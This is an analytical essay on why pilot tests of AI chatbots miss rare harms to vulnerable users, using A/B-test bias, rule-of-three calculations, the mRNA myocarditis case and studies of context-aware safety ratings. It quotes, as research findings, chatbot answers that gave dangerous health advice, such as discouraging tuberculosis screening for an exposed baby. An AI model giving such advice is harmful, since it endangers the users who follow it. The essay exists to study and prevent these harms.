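A release limited to vetted organisations leaves out most private use. About 70% of the use of ChatGPT's consumer plans is unrelated to work, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a study of 1.5 million conversations. About 11% of use is what OpenAI calls "expressing", which includes personal reflection and play. People in a vetted organisation use a model mostly for their jobs, under their employer's rules, and often with a colleague who would notice a bad answer. Months of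 trouble-free use in offices would therefore be weak evidence of how the model responds to a teenager who asks for advice after a breakup.

Volunteers are more varied, since anyone can sign up for an unfinished version, but signing up takes some interest in new technology and tolerance of faults. People who rely on a product for something urgent have good reason to stay with the version that works, and people who struggle with the ordinary version are unlikely to seek out a less stable one.

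Even small differences in people's willingness to volunteer can change the group a great deal. Suppose a fifth of the target population are experts, and 5% of experts volunteer but only 0.5% of everyone else does. Of every 1,000 people, 10 experts and 4 others will sign up, so experts will make up 71% of the testers. Recruiting more people in the same way won't change that share. Facebook's million volunteer testers on Android gave it a good chance of finding faults that affect only certain phones, but they had all chosen to run unfinished software.

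### Early adopters

When a product opens to the public, the people who sign up first often have a particular use for it, and those who come later may want something quite different.

ChatGPT's users changed quickly. OpenAI sorted them by whether their names were typically masculine or feminine, leaving out names it couldn't classify. The share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024, more than a year after the launch, to 52% by July 2025. By May 2025, the number of users was also growing more than four times as fast in poor countries as in the richest ones. A test on the users of early 2024 would have had too few women, and probably too few people from poor countries, to represent the users of 18 months later.

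A balanced set of names doesn't make the users representative in other ways, just as UK Biobank's close match on ethnicity didn't make its participants typical in health. How people use an AI system probably matters more to its safety than their sex does.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) uses data from one week in February 2026 to compare newer users of Anthropic's model Claude with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. The education needed to understand users' messages rose by almost a year of schooling for each year since they had joined. Personal matters took up 38% of the conversations of people who had joined a year earlier, compared with 44% for the newest users. The tasks that attracted the most experienced users included AI research and startup fundraising. Newer users were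 more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and ideas for party food.

Longer-standing users also got better results. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, although Claude itself judged success. Some of this gap arose because they brought different tasks. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about 4 points when it also controlled for country, type of use and choice of model.

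Anthropic thinks people may get better at using Claude with practice, but it points out that the early users chose to start early. Many may have been programmers, for example, who would have done well from the start. This matters for a release decision because newcomers' difficulties should fade within months if practice explains the gap between early and later users, but may persist if the early users were simply more skilled.

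Survivorship bias also affects these tests, because people who gave up on the product are no longer in the data. Suppose 1,000 people sign up and 300 of them have bad experiences. If 80% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones are still there a year later, 620 people remain, of whom only 60 had bad experiences. The share with bad experiences has fallen from 30% to about 10%, although the product hasn't improved. A company that tests its next version on loyal users has lost most of the people whom the last version served badly.

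The mix of users can shift in a few months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer site, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Student holidays explain part of this, but Anthropic also attributes it to a rise in sign-ups that brought in more casual users. Early adopters can also still be most of a product's users in one country after it has spread in another. Anthropic found that people in some poorer countries used Claude for more complex work than people in richer ones, because so few people there had started using it. A company that judged demand or risk in such a country by the current users there would learn only about a small technical minority.

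### Random samples of active users

A company can avoid relying on volunteers by running an A/B test, in which it randomly gives some of its ordinary users the new version and others the old one, then compares the groups. But only people who use the product during the test can enter it, so frequent users will be overrepresented. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, call this heavy-user bias.

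Suppose a user is active on any given day with probability p, regardless of what happened on other days. The chance of staying away for one day is 1 − p, and the chance of staying away for all k days of a test is (1 − p)^k. The chance of appearing at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Wang and colleagues imagine a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half visit on 50% of days. A one-day test will include all 100 heavy users and about 50 of the light ones, so heavy users will make up two-thirds of the test but only half of the population. Running the test for a week largely corrects this, because more than 99% of the light users will visit at least once. The test would have to run far longer if some people hardly ever used the product.

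| User is active on | Chance of appearing in 1 day | 7 days | 14 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of days | 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% of days | 10% | 52% | 77% | 95% |
| 1% of days | 1% | 7% | 13% | 25% |

Someone who is active on one day in 100 has a 13% chance of appearing in a two-week test and about a 5% chance of appearing in a five-day release like Uber's. A test would have to run for 69 days to give that person a 50% chance.

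Wang and colleagues worked out what this does to a common measure, the average effect of a new version per user per day. People who stay away add nothing to the total effect, so leaving them out doesn't change the total. It does reduce the number of users that the analysts divide by, which makes the average too large:

expected test result = true average effect ÷ share of users who appear

Suppose the new version of the 200-user website leads each user to make one extra purchase on every day they visit. The heavy users make one extra purchase a day and the light users average half of one, so the true average is 0.75. In a one-day test, everyone who appears makes one extra purchase, so the result is 1, which is a third too high.

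For longer tests, Wang and colleagues show that the error is approximately

true average effect × f(0) ÷ k

where f(0) measures how common extremely light users are (strictly, it is the density of users whose daily chance of being active is close to zero). Doubling the length of the test only halves this error. If there are no extremely light users, as in the 200-user example, the error shrinks much faster. In Wang and colleagues' experience, though, many websites have a lot of them.

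The 1/k result holds only if users don't affect one another, which rules out many tests on social networks, and the new version doesn't change how often people visit. The population must also stay the same throughout the test, and each user's chance of being active and average response to the new version must not change from day to day. Someone who turns to a chatbot only in a crisis doesn't fit this last condition, because their visits cluster on a few bad days, when a poor answer may do much more harm than usual.

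Where the assumptions hold, analysts can estimate most of the error from the test itself. Wang and colleagues do this with the jackknife, a method that recalculates a result after leaving out part of the data. If h(k) is the result from all k days, it differs from the truth by about b/k, where b is unknown. With one day left out, the result h(k − 1) differs from the truth by about b/(k − 1). The unknown b then cancels out of

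corrected result = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

In practice the analysts leave out each day in turn and use the average of those results as h(k − 1).

To check the method, Wang and colleagues simulated 14-day tests with 1,000 users in each group. The users' daily chances of being active were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true effect was 1/3. For such a population, the formula gives an uncorrected result of 0.357 from 14 days and 0.359 from 13 days. The correction multiplies the unrounded results by 14 and 13, which gives 5 and 4⅔, and subtracts the second from the first to get the true 1/3. In 100 simulated tests, the uncorrected results were too high by 0.0220 on average, and the corrected ones were too low by 0.0022, an error small enough to be chance.

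In another set of simulations, the new version had a larger effect when people had used the product only a few times. This novelty effect violates one of the correction's assumptions, and the correction worked less well. It reduced the average error from 0.0373 to 0.0132, about a third of its original size. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to real data, where it brought the results of short tests closer to the results of long ones.

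For the measure they analysed, heavy-user bias exaggerates an effect but doesn't make a harmful change look beneficial, because the total effect stays the same. It can do so for measures that give every person equal weight. Suppose a redesign raises satisfaction by one point for each of 100 daily users and lowers it by two points for each of 100 people who are active on 1% of days. The average across all 200 is a loss of 0.5 points. A two-week test would include all the daily users but only about 13 of the others, and would find an average gain of about 0.65 points.

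Random assignment can't prevent a test from over-representing expert and frequent users, because it only divides the people who use the software during the test. It does make those who get the new version comparable with those who keep the old one, so any large difference between the two groups is probably due to the new version.

### People excluded by rule

The most popular AI chatbots require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The figure comes from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. The share was 36% among 9-year-olds, 55% among 11-year-olds and 73% among 13-year-olds. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used AI at least once a week. Some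 of these children may have used products that admit children, but the age limits on the popular chatbots don't keep all children out.

A company that follows its own age limit can't recruit 10-year-olds as testers. A random sample of accounts may include some, but the company will probably count them as adults if they gave a false age or used a parent's account. Analysts sometimes correct for an under-represented group by reweighting, which means counting its members more heavily, but they can't do that if they don't know who the members are.

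People in crisis are missing from many trials of therapy chatbots, even though these trials are meant to study people with mental health problems. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. According to the trial's registration, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, participants had to be adults with symptoms of one of those conditions. The researchers excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis.

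In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Those with access to Therabot improved significantly more after both four and eight weeks. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice.

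As with the heart patients in RALES, the entry rules kept out many of the people at greatest risk, and staff monitored those who got in. The results are good evidence about Therabot under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot that anyone can download and use alone, particularly since suicidal thoughts came up even among people who had passed the screening.

The exclusions were still reasonable. Nobody knew how well the chatbot would respond to someone in acute danger, and it would be hard to justify leaving a suicidal person on a waiting list for weeks. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* cites reviews of digital treatments for depression and anxiety in which 60% to 90% of trials also excluded people based on suicide risk. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that studies of therapy chatbots mostly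 concern mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often leave out people with severe illness or several conditions. It argues that developers should either show that chatbots work for a wider range of patients or present them as tools for a narrow set of problems.

A safety claim can sound broader than the group studied. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Ash, a therapy chatbot that Slingshot AI offers to the public through app stores. They reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305. They included only adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, and excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe drug or alcohol problems, or suicidal thoughts serious enough to need immediate referral.

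The 305 users spent an average of nine hours with Ash, and their symptoms fell substantially. The study had no control group, and people who start treatment when they feel bad often improve anyway. Ash's automatic safeguards flagged 76 sessions, about 1% of the total, and clinicians who reviewed them found that Ash had provided details of crisis lines or emergency services every time. Hull and colleagues also tested the underlying model on written prompts about delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. It passed 87.7% of the time, and the safeguards blocked all the failed responses. These results are useful evidence about the excluded conditions, but they come from ten prompts, each run 100 times, not from people with those conditions.

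Hull and colleagues also included only users who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, the first of which came two weeks after the start. The 305 users in the analysis therefore could not include anyone who tried Ash once, found the conversation upsetting and never came back.

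## How large a group must be to reveal a rare harm

An early group can include vulnerable users and still be too small for any of them to come to harm. Vulnerable users are those more likely than most to be harmed by a given output, for example because of illness, age, poverty or isolation. Calculating how large a group must be is easy, but it requires guessing how common vulnerable users are and how often the product harms them.

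### The chance of seeing no cases

Suppose n people try a product. A share s of them are vulnerable, and each vulnerable person has a probability h of coming to harm during the test. To keep things simple, assume that the product harms nobody else and that harm to one person doesn't change the risk to another. Each participant then has a chance of s × h of becoming a case, so

expected cases = nsh

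The chance that a given participant does not become a case is 1 − sh. A test shows no cases only if this happens n times in a row:

chance of no cases = (1 − sh)^n

When sh is small, this is very close to e^(−nsh), where e is about 2.718, so the chance depends almost entirely on nsh, the expected number of cases. With one expected case, a test still has a 37% chance of showing none. With two the chance is 14%, and with three it is 5%. A company therefore needs about 3/(sh) people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

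In these formulas, s is the share of vulnerable people in the early group. It is often lower than their share of the target population, because staff and volunteers tend to be experts and some rules exclude vulnerable people.

### The rule of three

If a test finds no cases, the harm may still exist at a rate too low for the test to reveal. To find out how high that rate could be, call it p and look for the value that would give the test only a 5% chance of finding nothing:

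(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if no cases occur among n people, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a case.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 3%. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule for groups of more than 30. For a group of 30, it gives an upper bound of 10%, close to the exact bound of 9.5%.

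*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule as pessimistic, particularly when people use it to combine or compare risks. Suppose the old version of a product harmed 30 people in a million, and the new version has harmed none of 10,000 users. The rule gives the new version a bound of 300 in a million, ten times the old rate, but only because so few people have tried it. The test can rule out only risks above that bound, so the bound shouldn't be mistaken for an estimate of the risk.

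The bound also covers only people like those tested. If 10,000 adults use a chatbot without harm, the rate among similar adults is probably below 3 in 10,000, but the test gives no bound at all for children. For a harm that affects only vulnerable users, the useful number is how many of them took part. If the 10,000 adults included 15 vulnerable ones, the harm rate among vulnerable adults could still be as high as 18%. (With so few people the exact formula is better than the shortcut.)

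### A pilot of a chatbot

The share of vulnerable users is usually unknown, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show certain signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer, so even a very small percentage was a large number of people.

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million | Share of messages |
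|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates and warns that they may change materially. Based on the last column, someone who checks a product by reading 10,000 randomly chosen messages would find only about one with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

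Suppose OpenAI gives a new version to a pilot group for a week, and that it can harm only people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Then s is 0.15%. Suppose also that it harms one in 50 of those people during the week, so h is 2%. The 2% is invented. OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations can't supply a real figure, because their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

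With these numbers, three in every 100,000 users come to harm. The table compares pilots where vulnerable users are as common as in the target population with pilots where they are one-tenth as common.

| Pilot size | Expected cases, same share | Chance of none | Expected cases, ten times scarcer | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 97% | 0.003 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% | 0.03 | 97% |
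| 100,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | under 1% | 3 | 5% |

A pilot of 10,000 people would probably show no harm even if it were representative. If vulnerable users were ten times scarcer in the pilot than among all users, it would include only one or two of them on average, and 22% of such pilots would include none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a representative pilot would need about 100,000 people, and a pilot with too few vulnerable users would need about 1,000,000. If the company then released the new version to all 800 million users, the same rates would produce 24,000 cases in a week.

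One case may not be enough to stop a release. The representative pilot would need about 210,000 people to have a 95% chance of at least three cases.

A very large company can find that many. A random 1% of 800 million users is 8 million people, and the same rates would produce about 240 cases among them in a week. The company would then have to recognise the cases and work out whether the new version caused them.

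### Whether the product caused the harm

Some cases include direct evidence linking the product to the harm, such as a transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves. More often, the harm also happens to people who never used the product. Users with suicidal thoughts sometimes end up in hospital whichever chatbot they use, so a single admission during a pilot proves little. The company has to compare the pilot group's admission rate with that of a similar group using the old version.

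The size of that comparison depends on the two rates. If p₁ is the rate with the old version and p₂ the rate with the new one, a standard approximation is

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose 2.0% of vulnerable users have a mental health emergency in a given month with the old version and 2.2% with the new one. The formula gives about 80,000 vulnerable users per group. If vulnerable users are 0.15% of all users, the company needs over 50 million users in each group to include that many.

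Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a large effect takes far fewer users to detect. If the new version doubled the rate to 4%, about 1,140 vulnerable users per group would be enough, or about 760,000 users of all kinds.

These numbers also hold only if the company can tell which users are vulnerable. Suppose it can't, and 2.0% of all users have such an emergency in a normal month. If the new version raises the rate to 2.2% among vulnerable users only, the rate across all users rises by 0.0003 percentage points. Detecting that rise would take about 34 billion people per group, several times the world's population.

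*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models can perform well overall but poorly for rare users. Analysts can look at small groups separately, but Bi and colleagues warn that such groups are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance. If a company tests 20 separate groups and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is wrong. Accepting only a 0.25% chance in each group brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but nearly doubles the number of people needed in every group.

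### Missed cases and late ones

Someone also has to notice the harm. If a monitoring system catches a share r of the cases (its recall), the expected number of detected cases falls from nsh to nshr. With a recall of 50%, the representative pilot would need about 200,000 people instead of 100,000 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one case.

A company can raise recall by flagging more conversations, but more of the flags will then be false. OpenAI describes this as a trade-off between recall and precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

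False flags would outnumber real cases in the pilot too. A million users would produce 30 cases. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users would flag 24 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewers could read all of these, but they might disagree about how to judge them. Clinicians who rated whether ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

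Detection errors also affect estimates of s. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, and OpenAI didn't correct for this, those users would make up a third of its 0.15% estimate. If the system missed many users with suicidal plans, the true share could be higher than 0.15%. Anyone planning a pilot should probably try several values of s.

Much of the harm from a chatbot happens outside the conversation. A user who goes into hospital may stop writing, which looks the same in the company's records as a user losing interest.

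Harm that takes time to appear causes a similar loss. If only a share d of the eventual cases appear before the test ends, the company can expect to see nshrd of them. Suppose r is 50% and d is 20%. The representative pilot now needs about a million people for a 95% chance of detecting one case, and the pilot with fewer vulnerable users needs ten million. If no cases appear before the test ends, d is zero and adding people doesn't help. If emotional dependence on a chatbot takes months to develop, for example, a two-week test would reveal little about it even with 100 million users.

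### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccination

These calculations can be checked against the experience with Covid-19 vaccines, because researchers later measured the rate of a rare side effect that the first trials had not revealed: myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The FDA's *EUA amendment request for Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine for use in children* (2021), a briefing for its advisers, describes the main trial of that vaccine in people aged 16 or over. About 44,000 people took part, half of them assigned to the vaccine, which was about 91% effective.

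The first published results of this trial and of the trial of Moderna's similar vaccine included no cases of myocarditis, according to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*. The US authorised both vaccines in December 2020. The first reports of myocarditis after vaccination came from Israel in April 2021.

Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022), in *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, examined reports to a national system that accepts suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. By the end of August 2021, Americans had received 354 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines, and 1,626 reports met the definition of myocarditis. The study compared the rate in the week after vaccination with the expected weekly rate, based on insurance claims from 2017 to 2019. These are the figures for males after a second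 dose of the Pfizer vaccine, with the number of people a trial would need according to the rule of three.

| Age | Reported cases per million doses | Expected without vaccination | Males needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | 70.7 | 0.5 | 42,000 |
| 16–17 | 105.9 | 1.3 | 28,000 |
| 18–24 | 52.4 | 1.8 | 57,000 |
| 25–29 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 174,000 |
| 30–39 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 423,000 |
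| 40–49 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 857,000 |
| 50–64 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.4 million |

The main trial would probably have missed the problem whatever the ages of its participants. Among all recipients of a second dose of the Pfizer vaccine, there were about 10 reported cases per million. At that rate, a trial with 22,000 vaccinated people and the same mix of ages as the public would have 0.2 cases on average, and 81% of such trials would have none. Even if all 22,000 had been boys of 16 or 17, there would have been only 2.3 cases on average and a 10% chance of none.

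The mix of ages mattered more once millions of people were getting the vaccine. Oster and colleagues suggest that the cases may have gone undiscovered for months because younger people became widely eligible later. At the rates in the table, vaccinating ten million men aged 50 to 64 would lead to about seven reports, but about eight cases would be expected in that week anyway. Vaccinating 100,000 boys aged 16 or 17 would lead to about 11 reports, which would have revealed the problem because chance alone would produce only one case in about seven such groups.

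The low background rate of myocarditis made it much easier to attribute cases to the vaccine than it would be for a common illness. Timing helped too, since half of the cases after a second dose began within two days. Participants in the Pfizer trial eventually reported two cases. A man of 55 or over developed myocarditis 28 days after his second dose, and the investigator judged it unrelated to the vaccine. A boy who had received a placebo at 15 got the vaccine at 16 and developed inflammation of the heart two days after his second dose. The investigator thought the vaccine might well have caused it, and the FDA agreed.

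Trials in younger people were even smaller. In May 2021 the FDA authorised the vaccine for ages 12 to 15, based on a trial in which 1,131 adolescents had received it. Neither of the two cases came from this group. By the rule of three, if no cases occur among 1,131 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 2,650 per million. If half of them were boys, the upper bound for boys is about 5,300 per million, or 75 times the rate that Oster and colleagues later found.

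For ages 5 to 11, the company added a second set of participants so that the FDA could better assess serious side effects, including myocarditis. This raised the number of vaccinated children from 1,518 to 3,109, and none had myocarditis. The upper bound on the risk fell from about 2,000 per million to about 1,000, still far too high to rule out the risk already known in adolescents. The FDA assumed that younger children would face the same risk as those aged 12 to 15, even though the trial had found no cases and their dose was a third as large. It still predicted that the benefits would clearly outweigh the risk at most of the infection rates it considered.

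The reported rates are probably too low, because many cases never reach a voluntary reporting system. In the FDA's briefing, confirmed reports gave a rate of about 71.5 per million second doses in males aged 16 or 17, but insurance claims showed an excess risk of close to 200 per million fully vaccinated. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the claims figure includes pericarditis (inflammation of the lining around the heart) and covers both doses. Oster and colleagues also thought under-reporting was more likely than over-reporting, since most of the reports they checked were genuine.

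Most patients recovered quickly. Among those under 30 whose records Oster and colleagues could review, 96% went into hospital, but 87% of those discharged had no symptoms when they left. At the first authorisation, no data existed beyond two months after vaccination, according to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021). Two months was long enough for myocarditis to appear, but too short to show whether it did lasting damage.

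In a safety notice, the FDA (2025) estimated about 27 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis per million doses of the 2023–2024 vaccines in males aged 12 to 24. It also described a study of about 300 people who had developed myocarditis after the original vaccines. Heart scans about five months later still commonly showed signs of injury, though some had improved. Nobody yet knew whether these signs predicted later heart problems, and the studies the FDA had required from the manufacturers were still under way.

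## Why the same AI system can be safe for one user and harmful to another

The same vaccine caused far more myocarditis in teenage boys than in older men. An AI system can also be much more dangerous to some users than to others, partly because the same answer can be harmless to most people and harmful to a few. Advice on fasting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The system may also give some people worse answers, perhaps because they write in a second language.

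An early group of healthy, educated English speakers would probably miss both problems. If everyone gets the same answer, advice that is dangerous for people outside the group will be in the pilot's records, but it will look fine because it didn't hurt the people who received it. If some people get worse answers, the records will contain only the better ones.

### The same answer, rated twice

Reviewers often give AI responses context-blind ratings, meaning they judge a response without knowing who asked for it. In a context-aware rating, they judge whether the response is safe for a particular user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) compared the two.

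The researchers prepared 48 questions based on Reddit posts, half about health and half about personal finance, and left out all personal details. They put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, such as age, income, debt, health and family situation. The highly vulnerable users had several problems that made one another worse.

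Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, judged the responses. It scored each response on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be and how good its safeguards were, then gave an overall rating from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated the same responses with and without a user profile.

| Model and subject | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
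| GPT-5, health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5, finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, the ratings fell by about two points, from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, the responses were at least as safe as the context-blind ratings suggested.

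One question asked how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The answer suggested eating a little less, walking more, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks, which is sensible advice for most adults. But one of the profiles described a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia, and counting calories and tracking her weight could trigger a relapse. The answer did advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only after all the instructions.

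A financial example is less convincing. A single parent earning $18,000 a year and owing $3,500 on credit cards asked whether to save or invest a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the answer suggested putting the money in a savings account at first, where it would earn much less than the debt cost. But the answer also recommended paying off high-interest debt. It was badly organised for someone under financial stress, though its main advice was sound.

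### Telling the model more

Real users often mention something about themselves, which might help a model give safer advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts from the profiles to the questions. In one version they started with the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety, and in another with the facts regular AI users said they were most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

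When the question included five personal facts, the average rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. The gap between context-blind and context-aware ratings shrank but didn't close. In health, it was still 1.3 to 1.4 points, compared with more than two points for Claude and Gemini when the question contained no personal facts. In finance, it fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 points.

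The experiment doesn't show why a gap remained. The judge had all 14 facts and the model had only five, so some of the missing facts may have mattered. But for questions about diet, both lists of five included the user's health, which would have included the girl's anorexia. So some answers may have given too little weight to what the user had said.

The judge's instructions could also explain part of the gap, because they allowed it to lower a rating by one point if the user was highly vulnerable and raise it by one point if the user had strong resources. This rule could account for up to half of the original two-point fall and most of the gap that remained. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the judge's ratings against those of human experts. They put more weight on the direction of the effect, which was the same for all three models and both subjects, than on its exact size.

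A pilot limited to people with low vulnerability would have given no warning, because GPT-5's health advice scored 5.4 for them, slightly better than its context-blind rating of 5.1. Even a representative pilot could miss the problem if the company looked only at the average. If 60% of users had low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high, the average would be 4.9, still close to the context-blind rating. The company would have to look at the most vulnerable users separately to find their rating of 3.0.

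### Health conversations in four countries

Tests with imaginary users can't show how often real people get dangerous advice. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health. About 60% of the users had at least one health conversation.

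Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the responses on the scale from *Safe for Whom?*. For the context-blind ratings, it could read up to five earlier exchanges in the same conversation but nothing else about the user. Each conversation received the score of its worst response, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted a score of 3 or below as high-risk.

About one in five health conversations was high-risk, but more than half of the people who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. The most common score in every country was 7, and only 4% to 6% of conversations got a 1.

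Questions about a particular condition, its treatment or its medicines were the riskiest, with 40% to 48% of these conversations rated high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. In one conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. In another, it recommended diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. Anyone with the relevant medical knowledge could see that these answers were bad, so a context-blind rating was enough to catch them.

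### What the users had said before

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then looked for dangers that depended on the user. They had an AI model extract lasting facts relevant to health from each person's earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness, a habit or a family conflict. The judge then rated the responses again for that person. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 users, because the others had no earlier conversations that revealed anything useful.

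| Country | High-risk, all health conversations | High-risk, those with a profile: context-blind | Context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Knowing the user's history raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. The increase applies only to the conversations with a profile, which were already riskier than average, so adding it to the one-in-five figure for all health conversations would be wrong.

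Across the four countries, the context-blind ratings would put about 293 of every 1,000 conversations with a profile in the high-risk group and 707 in the low-risk group. When the ratings take the profiles into account, about 182 of the 707, or roughly one in four, become high-risk. About 26 of the 293 become low-risk, typically because the danger doesn't apply to that user. The high-risk total therefore rises from about 293 to 449.

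The profiles also changed which topics looked dangerous. Fitness and lifestyle advice had been among the safer topics, with 28% to 38% of conversations rated high-risk. With the profiles, that share rose to 55% to 68%, at least as high as for questions about symptoms. Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the next-largest increase and became the riskiest type in India, where the high-risk share rose from 41% to 62%. The share rose less for questions about symptoms and conditions, probably because much of their danger was already visible in the answers.

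A user in India asked about toning muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting. The context-blind rating was 6, because the main danger was a minor injury from poor form. The context-aware rating was 1, because the user had previously mentioned surgery on the small intestine, and heavy lifting could cause a hernia at the site of the operation. A user in Brazil got apparently harmless advice on becoming closer to a relative. That rating fell from 7 to 1 because the user had earlier described childhood abuse by that relative.

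A company that sorts topics by risk without considering users' circumstances would probably put its best safeguards on medical questions and treat fitness advice as routine. A pilot of healthy people would support that decision, since most of them could lift weights without trouble.

### How far to trust the ratings

The 1,252 users were not a representative sample, since they all did paid online tasks and were willing to share their entire ChatGPT history. People with the most sensitive health problems may have been the least willing to share theirs. Only about 20% of the users with health conversations were over 35. Conversations with older users were more likely to become high-risk when the judge saw the users' profiles, apparently because older users had disclosed more illnesses and medicines. An older sample might therefore have had a larger increase in high-risk conversations.

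The ratings also measure only risk, because nobody followed up with the users to find out whether they took the advice or whether it hurt them. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one, but wasn't checking them blind and didn't look for dangerous responses that the judge had missed.

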